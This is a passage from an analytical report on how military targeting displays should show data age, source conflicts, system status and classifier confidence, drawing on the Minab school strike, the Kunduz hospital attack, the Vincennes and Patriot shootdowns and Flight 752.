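Aid organisations try to fill some of these gaps by telling armed forces where they work. In Syria, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, began running a notification system in 2014. Organisations could email OCHA a completed template for a fixed site or a journey, and OCHA forwarded the information to the warring parties without changing or checking it. OCHA has also run systems for Lebanon, Yemen and Ukraine, and the systems vary widely.

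One wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude in these emails moves a hospital's recorded position by between 110 metres and a kilometre. Military analysts must then spend time deciding whether each entry is genuine, and errors in a few entries give a force an excuse to disregard the rest. Journeys are harder to record accurately, because a convoy that leaves two hours late will not be at the position listed on the form. The display should show who sent the notification, when it arrived, whether anyone has verified it and, for a convoy, when the information expires.

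Protective emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, are supposed to let a soldier recognise a medical unit on sight, but a sensor may not detect them. An emblem on a wall is invisible from directly overhead, and painted cloth may not stand out in an infrared image at night. Software trained to find only vehicles and weapons will miss an emblem that a person would spot. A medical unit is protected even without an emblem, so the operator's screen can fairly show "no emblem visible, infrared, 02:10", but "unmarked building" is likely to mislead.

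### When sources disagree

A database entry from 2015 might list a building as a barracks, while a notification from 2024 lists it as a clinic and today's drone video shows two armed men at the door. Software that must produce one label will use the source its designers weighted most heavily. If that is the database, the operator sees "barracks" and has no reason to suspect that the sources disagree. The operator needs to see the disagreement because the rules on doubt in the 1977 Protocol apply when the evidence conflicts.

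The simplest remedy is to keep the entries separate and show the date and origin of each. Origins matter because entries that agree may not be independent. Three databases may all list a barracks because two of them copied the third. A display that counts these as three sources overstates the evidence. With a record of provenance (where each item came from, when, and who changed it), an operator could trace all three entries to one analyst in 2015.

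The system should rank disagreements between sources by their consequences, because an operator with a long list of targets cannot study them all. Disagreements about what a building is for, or whether civilians are inside, should appear next to the recommendation. The many trivial ones, such as two spellings of a village's name, can stay in the file.

### Making a collateral damage estimate

An American military briefing of November 2009 describes how planners estimate collateral damage. They first confirm that they have positively identified the target. They then look for civilians and protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects. If they find any, they try to reduce the danger, for example with a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building, or a different direction of approach. If people are still at risk, they estimate how many the strike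 would kill or injure. This estimate helps determine which commander must approve the strike.

For each nearby building, the last step is roughly a multiplication:

expected casualties = affected floor area × people per square metre × share of those people whom the weapon would kill or injure

Suppose the blast would affect 400 square metres of the clinic beside the warehouse from the previous section. A reference table gives 10 people per 100 square metres for clinics by day, or 40 people in the affected area. If the weapon would hurt a quarter of them, the estimate is 10 casualties. The table gives two people per 100 square metres at night, or eight people in the same area, so the estimate falls to two casualties.

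The figure of 10 uses a density from a table about clinics in general, though it can look like a fact about this clinic. If displaced families are sleeping in the corridors and the building holds 120 people, the estimate should be 30. If the walls are also mud brick and the planners assumed concrete, the weapon might hurt half of them, and the estimate should be 60. Tables can also assume the wrong calendar. Iran's school week starts on Saturday, when schools in Europe and America are closed.

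The 2009 briefing warns that the method leaves out passers-by and passing cars that the planners don't know about, as well as secondary explosions, such as the shells in the warehouse going off.

The same average can describe very different risks. Ten expected casualties may mean that the strike will almost certainly hurt about ten people. It may also mean a nine-in-ten chance of hurting nobody and a one-in-ten chance of hurting a hundred, because the building is a wedding hall and nobody knows whether there is a wedding. In the second case, a phone call or a drone pass could remove nearly all the risk, but a commander who sees only "10" does not know that the check is worth making.

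The most important assumption is the target's identity, which planners accept at the start. If the database lists a school as a naval building, planners using the method will count the people inside as naval staff, and the estimate of civilian harm can be very low even if every later step is correct. No published account gives the estimate for the strike on the school in Minab.

The display can keep the single figure, which commanders need to compare with a cut-off value, and add the assumption that most affects it, for instance "10 by day, 30 if displaced families are inside, occupancy last checked 12 days ago". The operator can then ask someone to check the occupancy.

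### The Maven Smart System

The American armed forces now bring much of this information together in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the earlier drone-video programme. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, and staff use it for work ranging from targeting to command and control. According to Military Times, the inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and the software can classify targets, recommend weapons and assemble strike plans.

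Maven's users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

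According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven's image recognition identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and they matter most for vehicles and other things that the software must find itself. For a fixed site such as a naval base, staff normally start from a list that people have compiled over decades.

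Combining so many inputs into one picture helps a commander follow a large operation. But when a base appears as a single symbol, the operator can't tell whether it is based on ten recent sources or one old entry, a difference that was decisive in Minab.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The missiles killed at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties and identified many of the dead by name, counts at least 157 people killed in total and 95 wounded. Some other tallies are higher.

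Anyone comparing satellite images could have seen that the site had changed. Brumfiel (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, writes that the wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, and a wall around a clinic on the site in 2022 or 2023. The Los Angeles Times found that workers appeared to have finished the school's walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts and appeared in Iranian business listings.

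What happened inside the American military is harder to establish. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to journalists. They said the strike resulted from many small decisions and missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic decision.

One opportunity came in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on, so the remarks never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody corrected the database. A "last reviewed" date on a screen could therefore have been recent even though the description was wrong.

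The New York Times has reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, painted surfaces and pitch were already there, and its age would explain only part of the failure. Someone also needed to look at the images closely enough, or compare them with earlier ones, and then change the label.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this shortened the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's objectives. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Minab site still had its old classification in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the system included it among the recommended targets for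 the first day.

The same officials said that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that other parties are responsible for the data and for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing shows that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the data in Maven, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added checks for inconsistencies.

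Other checks might have caught the error. In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed proposed targets, mapping the surrounding civilian sites and assessing who was likely to be there. Nobody from Centcom's team reviewed Minab, partly because the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one and partly because planners had left it out. A review might still have missed the error, since the specialists might have started from the same faulty entry. American doctrine also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand, but that nobody has established whether it used this procedure.

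### Human-kept data and reliance on the software

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to preliminary findings, the United States was responsible for the strike, and that outdated targeting data might have caused it. The same day, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be to blame and called the strike human error in wartime, a remark quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

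Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave Albergotti the fullest case for this view. They said people had compiled the list, failed to notice the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. They argued that software would have been less likely to make the mistake because it can take in far more information. A closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

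The argument is persuasive about where the wrong entry came from, but weaker as a defence of how staff used the software. Human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. So the tool best suited to detecting change was used only after a person had noticed something odd. A reviewer with one picture and the label "naval facility" had little reason to ask for it.

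The later accounts from inside the investigation also list over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. These explanations are compatible. Analysts left a wrong description in the database, the software passed it on quickly, and some of the people who received it assumed the software had checked it. They would have been less likely to assume this if the screen had shown when someone last confirmed the building's function.

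According to The Decoder's summary of his remarks, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also says targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. If he is right, militaries with better displays would still need more people trained to act on them.

### The UN mission and the unreleased Pentagon report

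On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike on the school in Minab and that it was a war crime. The mission classed it as an indiscriminate attack, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States had struck while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

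The mission also found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry emphasised the building's outdated classification. Both accounts may be true, since planners who believed the site was a naval facility would readily believe that a commander was there. But they call for different checks, because a current photograph might correct the classification but would not show whether the commander was inside.

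The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March but was not known to have released a report by early December 2026. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said senior officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the November US elections. Other officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

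### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew could watch the building as they fired, and no AI chose the target. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, summarised the US investigation that November, and US Central Command released a redacted version of the report in April 2016.

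In this case the hospital was correctly recorded on the military's no-strike list. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces, most recently on 29 September by its own account.

The aircrew took off more than an hour early because they believed there was an emergency on the ground, and they left without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. During the flight, an equipment fault cut off their email, electronic messages and video transmission. Afghan troops wanted support against a nearby Afghan intelligence service building, which they believed insurgents had occupied. The American commander on the ground could not see that building or the hospital.

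He passed on the right coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away to avoid a suspected missile. This made its targeting system less accurate, and the system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the verbal description and found the hospital. When the gunship later moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. The investigators noted that no recognised medical emblem was readily visible to the crew at night.

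One minute before firing, the crew radioed headquarters at Bagram air base that they were about to attack and gave the coordinates of the building in their sights, which was the hospital. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. An automatic comparison would probably have found the match, and it takes almost no computing power. MSF phoned about twelve minutes into the attack to report it, but by the time headquarters understood the mistake, the gunship had stopped firing.

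Kunduz and Minab would have required different displays. At Kunduz, the crew needed a current copy of a correct list, and headquarters needed a program that compared each target with it. At Minab, such a comparison would have helped only if the school was on the list, and nothing published suggests that it was. The staff there needed to see how old the building's description was, along with the 2019 note that conflicted with it.

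The legal conclusions also differ. The American investigators found that some personnel at Kunduz had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but they did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The UN mission applied a broader test to Minab, under which recklessness can be enough for a war crime.

### A direct interface for aid organisations

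Some researchers have proposed replacing emailed notifications with a direct interface between aid organisations and the AI systems that armed forces use for surveillance and reconnaissance. An organisation would log in with military-issued credentials, or pass other security checks, and submit the location of a hospital or convoy. The system would first verify that the message came from that organisation.

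The military would then check the organisation's entry against other sources. Image recognition could search satellite pictures of the location for a hospital with the usual markings. Other software could look for geotagged photographs online, calls from the reported address or mentions of the hospital in intelligence reports. The military would tell the organisation that it had checked the entry and was using it, or send a query if something did not match. It could also warn the organisation of dangers such as unexploded bombs on a road.

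Such a system could correct some of the faults of emailed forms. It could check coordinates against an image, flag a mistyped latitude the same day, and repeat the check for as long as the hospital stayed open. It would also record that the military had received the location, making it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Supporters also argue that states with the technology are obliged to build such a system, because the law requires them to protect aid workers.

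The same data could help an attacker who wants to hit hospitals. A UN board of inquiry that covered places on the UN's notification list reported in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably bombed several civilian facilities in north-west Syria. A live connection would reveal more than an email does, including the movements of staff and patients. It might also compromise an aid organisation's neutrality, or appear to, if one side came to see its workers as a source of intelligence for the other. Militaries worry that an enemy could use the connection to break into their systems or send them false hospital locations to shield weapons.

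Notification can also create a false sense of security. A confirmation message shows only that a site is in the system, but an aid worker may take it as a promise that nobody will attack. The Kunduz hospital was on the right list and its staff had reason to feel protected, but an interface with headquarters would not have put that list on the gunship. Military staff can make the opposite mistake and assume that any building without a notification is free of civilians. The proposal covers aid organisations, so a local school such as the one in Minab would probably have had no account. A display that marks notified sites should also show which nearby buildings nobody has checked.

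## Showing what the system is doing and where its limits lie

The operator needs information about the system as well as the scene. A map that marks the unchecked buildings around a clinic depends on sensors, radio links and software, and any of these can fail while the picture still looks normal. If the link to a drone drops and the screen keeps showing the last frame, a courtyard that was empty in that frame will still look empty after people walk into it.

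Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, reproduce a list of requirements for human control of a military system. People must understand how the system operates in its environment and be able to monitor its reliability.

The table below turns this into things a screen could show. The messages are invented.

| What the operator needs to know | Example on the screen | Mistake it could prevent |
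|---|---|---|
| Current mode | "Automatic: fires without confirmation" | Believing that the weapon will wait for approval |
| Next action | "Will engage track 12 in 40 seconds" | Learning of the plan only when the weapon fires |
| Sensor health and alignment | "Radar working; direction not checked since vehicle moved" | Trusting a bearing that is wrong |
| Lost links | "No contact with headquarters since 02:06" | Taking silence for agreement |
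| Software or model version | "Version 8, installed yesterday" | Relying on experience with version 7 |
| Tested conditions | "Tested by day in open desert; now night, town" | Assuming that good test results apply here |

### Observability, predictability and directability

Puscas wants operators to be able to observe a weapon, predict what it will do and direct it. Engineering researchers call these abilities observability, predictability and directability, and each requires something different on the screen.

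A status strip along the top of the screen is a simple way to show operators what the system is doing. It might read "manual mode, video live, headquarters link lost". The strip should also show the time of the last good signal, because a frozen "video live" message looks the same as a current one.

To help operators predict what the weapon will do, the display can show its planned path and the event that would trigger its next step. Madison and colleagues describe a similar practice that American commanders already use with people, the back briefing, in which subordinates explain in detail how they intend to carry out a mission so that the commander can correct the plan beforehand. A weapon that displays "will search this street, then engage any vehicle matching a launcher" gives its supervisor the same chance. If the street contains a bus depot, the supervisor can recognise, before a bus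 appears, that the weapon might mistake one for a launcher.

Directability requires a control that changes what the system does and evidence that the change took effect. For example, an operator might drag the edge of the search area to exclude the depot. The screen should first show the new boundary as "sent" and then as "accepted by weapon", because an operator who sees the line move may assume that the weapon is already using the new boundary. Controls for stopping an attack need the same confirmation.

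A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an operator with an excellent display may see a weapon turn towards the wrong vehicle but have no way to redirect it. Three air-defence disasters show what can happen when people lack some of this knowledge. None involved machine learning, which makes it easier to trace exactly what the equipment showed.

### The altitude of Iran Air Flight 655

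On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts the first official account, in which the aircraft was diving, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), relies on magnetic tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which show a steady climb. The airliner was at 7,000 feet when it was 29 nautical miles away,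 9,200 feet at 22 miles, 11,230 feet at 16 miles, and about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship.

Several members of the crew believed the aircraft was descending. In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed on data about aircraft, repeatedly reported a falling altitude. Another operator remembered seeing 7,800 feet at a range of ten miles and said he could not get the figure out of his mind. Fogarty traced a similar recollection to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

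The captain mainly watched four screens, each 42 inches square. They showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, along with a text label, but they couldn't show its altitude in real time. An operator had to select the aircraft at a console and read its altitude from a small text display. To know whether it was climbing, the operator had to compare that number with an earlier one.

Another feature of the equipment contributed to the crew's belief that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Military ships identify aircraft by sending a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The operator set a "gate", the distance from which the equipment would accept replies, but the gate did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected. It stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. The Airbus sent only a civilian code, and Fogarty concluded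 that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code that the crew associated with F-14s.

An operator then attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the large screen. Everyone who looked up could see the label but not the single, momentary signal it was based on. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the screen.

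The map also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The aircraft was a little over three miles from the centreline, well inside the corridor, but the captain counted that distance as a sign of hostility.

### Design or stress

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written when the findings leaked, summed up the early verdict in its title. Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly, and Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed. He thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

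Two Navy medical specialists suggested stress as an explanation. One of the ship's guns had jammed, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment were falling from the desks. They suggested that once the coordinator was convinced the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack, a process they called "scenario fulfilment". General George Crist, who reviewed the report, noted that the captain's main air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser trusted his colleagues' reports instead.

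Much in the investigation also supports the design explanation. Fogarty considered it entirely possible that the coordinator had read out the range, which really was falling, and that others had mistaken it for altitude, or that he had mixed up the two numbers on his display. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the gate follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest.

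Officers on the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. The *Sides* was not fighting the boats, which suggests that stress was the cause, but it was also a different type of ship with different displays, so the comparison can't show which of the two was responsible.

They also conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. Remembering one number while waiting for the next is easy in a quiet room but much harder during a gun battle. A design that requires operators to do this in combat makes their stress more dangerous. An upward arrow beside the aircraft would have removed the need to compare numbers, though a crew convinced it was under attack might still have ignored the arrow.

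The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that this fact alone would have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. But Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Puscas, who blames an overly complex display, writes that the airliner was moving away from the ship, but the tapes show that it was approaching. A better display would therefore have removed one sign of an attack but left others.

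### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts how American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, and both crew members died.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. As a result, a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

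The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment, and some such failures may not have triggered a cockpit warning. The pilots had a procedure for flying without a working transponder, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

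The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a simpler transponder query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The inquiry judged that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

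*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that an American inquiry blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. These findings differ in emphasis from the British ones but are consistent with them. They do not explain why the procedures treated a missing reply as such strong evidence of a missile.

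The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, whose pilot, Nathan White, was killed on 2 April. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the military inquiry attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives more detail in *Army of None*. After the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently only to prepare them. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, a message such as "making launchers ready will fire on track 7" might have saved the pilot.

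The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. This protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The around 60 batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake per observation, three million observations would be expected to produce three.

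The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down had themselves decided to launch. They needed to know how broad the "missile" category was, and that the lack of a transponder reply could have an innocent cause.

### A false bearing near Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, minutes after it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation.

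According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, the unit had moved and its crew had failed to realign the system with north. A mobile radar measures a target's direction relative to its own vehicle, and the system adds the vehicle's heading to get a compass bearing. If the vehicle turns but the stored heading stays the same, every bearing is wrong by the same amount.

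The airliner was south-east of the unit, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west. An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's international airport therefore seemed to be approaching the capital from another direction.

At this angle, the distance between an aircraft's true position and its displayed position is about 1.6 times its range (2 × sin 53.5° ≈ 1.6). An airliner 10 kilometres away would appear 16 kilometres from its true position. Its range, height and speed would still be correct, and a light showing that the radar was working would be green.

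A constant error is easy to find if the system can compare its data with another source. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, and civilian controllers knew where they were. Software could have compared those positions with the radar picture and found that every aircraft was displaced by the same angle. Even without that data, a display could have removed its "aligned" status whenever the vehicle moved and restored it only after someone completed the check.

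The Iranian investigators also reported that the operator tried to tell his coordination centre about the target, but the message did not get through. He fired without approval, which the rules forbade.

Canada lost many citizens and residents in the disaster, and its Transportation Safety Board complained that the Iranian report did not give the underlying reasons for the launch. A separate Canadian forensic team, which published its analysis in June 2021, had no access to the missile crew or their equipment. It found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, and concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own after mistaking the airliner for a hostile target. It also held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners and for poor command and control of units on high alert.

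The misaligned radar gave a false bearing, which explains why the aircraft seemed to come from the wrong direction but not why one person could launch two missiles without approval, or why airliners were taking off within his range. The Canadian criticism matters for designers because they may be tempted to blame the radar alone, since it is a specific technical fault that an engineer can fix.

### Why machine learning makes limits harder to show

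Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so an investigator could read them and conclude that they were too broad. The system could also have displayed them to its operators. Software that learns from examples has no such written criteria. Its limits depend on the examples it learned from and on which features of those examples it uses, and its developers may not know which features those are.

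Such software can also give a wrong answer without any component breaking or any error message appearing. Suppose an image classifier has learned only the categories lorry, tank and bus. A common design divides a score of 100 per cent among them. If the camera shows a mobile clinic with a folded awning, the software has no category for it and may report "lorry, 94 per cent". Even if the percentage were low, the operator could not tell from it that the right category was missing.

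A display can compare current conditions with those of the tests. If developers tested the classifier by day, in dry weather and from below 3,000 metres, the system can warn the operator when the drone climbs to 5,000 metres at dusk. The comparison covers only conditions that someone thought to record, so the operator gets no warning about one that nobody considered, such as a town where displaced families have stretched tarpaulins over their cars.

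The test record shown to operators must match the software version in use. An update may make the system better at recognising tanks but worse at recognising ambulances. An operator who has worked with the software for six months will expect it to behave as before, so the display should show which test results apply to the new version and which came from the old one.

Researchers have developed out-of-distribution detectors to catch unforeseen conditions. These estimate how far an image differs from the training examples and flag it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also produces more false alarms.

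A 2023 study based on OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compared dozens of detectors of unfamiliar images on everyday photographs. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detectors scored around 95 per cent when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training set. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object that resembled the familiar ones, the best scores on the benchmark's largest test were just under 80 per cent.

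Detecting unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones is harder than detecting obvious mismatches, and more important for protecting civilians. A detector may easily flag a picture of the sea in software meant for roads, but an operator would notice that too. Both would find it harder to spot a mobile clinic that resembles a military lorry. However, commanders can't use scores from tests on photographs of household objects and animals to estimate how often a military detector would fail, because such photographs are a poor guide to drone video.

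Yucen Lily Li and colleagues made a more basic criticism in 2025, arguing that many popular detectors measure the wrong thing. These detectors look for unusual features or for uncertainty between the known categories, and neither is the same as being unfamiliar. The software may be uncertain about a blurred picture of an ordinary lorry but certain about a clinic that was not in its training data. If they are right, adjusting the threshold will not solve the problem.

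A detector that catches only some unfamiliar scenes can still be better than none, provided that operators don't treat the absence of a warning as approval. The message "No unfamiliar features detected; detector untested on infrared" is less misleading than "within limits".

### Can a simple display be too simple?

All these additions could fill a screen. Puscas reports that many specialists in cognitive engineering, who study how people think and work with machines, distrust the obvious solution of showing less. They include John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. In their view, a cleaner interface hides the complexity of a weapon and its surroundings from operators but does not reduce it.

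The Patriot and USS Vincennes accidents are good evidence that operators need to see the basis for an identification. Patriot used a simple missile symbol for a category broad enough to include an RAF Tornado. The "F-14" label given to an Iranian airliner in the Vincennes case was also simple. In both cases the crew faced a difficult question but saw a clear answer, and they most needed to know how the system or a colleague had arrived at it.

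Still, designers are sometimes right to hide parts of a system from operators. Puscas describes studies of people who flew reconnaissance drones and wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look without controlling the aircraft's roll and pitch. Designers could remove those controls because the aircraft could stabilise itself and the operators' task was to see the ground. This does not justify hiding the age of an image or the reason for a classification, since either could change a decision to attack.

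Designers can try to meet the objection by presenting information in layers. The top layer shows the recommendation, the current mode and any condition that makes the recommendation doubtful. Selecting the recommendation opens the evidence behind it, and a third layer holds test results and technical detail for specialists. This lets an operator with twenty seconds use the top layer without having to read the detail that a legal adviser might spend an hour on.

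The *Vincennes* case shows a weakness in layered displays. The large screens were in effect the crew's top layer, and the text displays were the lower one. The correct altitude was on a text display directly in front of an officer who did not look at it. A layered display therefore needs a rule for moving facts to the top layer. If a classification depends on a single signal that has not recurred, the top layer should show this without anyone having to ask.

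The other part of the reply is training. Puscas stresses that operators need a good mental model of the system before they use it, including how it may change over time if it learns. For Patriot crews, that would have meant practising with friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles, failed transponders and no contact with headquarters. They would then have known that a missile symbol could be a friendly aircraft, even if the screen showed only the symbol. Such training is expensive, and part of it becomes obsolete when the software changes every few weeks. A force that cannot retrain its operators that often has reason to install fewer updates, even if each one is slightly more accurate.

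## Showing how sure the system is and why

In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that appeared on their screen as a missile. The screen did not show how often such symbols were wrong. Many AI systems attach a percentage to each identification, but the operator still has to know whether the percentage is reliable, what it refers to and what evidence it is based on.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If software labels a thousand vehicles "military, 90 per cent" and about 900 of them are military, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 600 are, it is overconfident.

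To measure calibration, engineers take a large set of identifications whose true answers they know and sort them into groups by stated confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of identifications in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

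Suppose a test has 1,000 identifications. The software gives 600 of them a confidence of 60 per cent, and 360 of those (60 per cent) are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 95 per cent, but only 300 of those (75 per cent) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. This modest-sounding figure doesn't show that all of the error is in the high-confidence group, where an operator in a hurry will look for targets first. A force that buys such software should therefore ask for the figures for each group.

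A system's confidence rating can be far higher than its accuracy. Military Times reports that, according to Daniel Simpson, then a US Air Force general, an experimental targeting system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. An operator who trusted that rating would have expected one error in ten, but about three in four results were wrong. Simpson blamed the training data.

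A good average can also hide bad results for the vehicles that matter most under IHL. Suppose software labels 900 lorries and 100 ambulances, with 90 per cent confidence in each label. It labels 855 lorries and 45 ambulances correctly, or 900 of the 1,000 vehicles. The software is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it mislabels more than half of the ambulances. Testers can discover this only if they include enough ambulances to calculate a separate figure for them.

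Even a perfectly calibrated system may be useless. If one vehicle in 100 in a town is military, software that gives every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being military is calibrated, but it can't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

### Why "90 per cent accurate" misleads

Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. A drone watches 10,000 vehicles, first in a town where one in 100 is military and then near a front line where half are.

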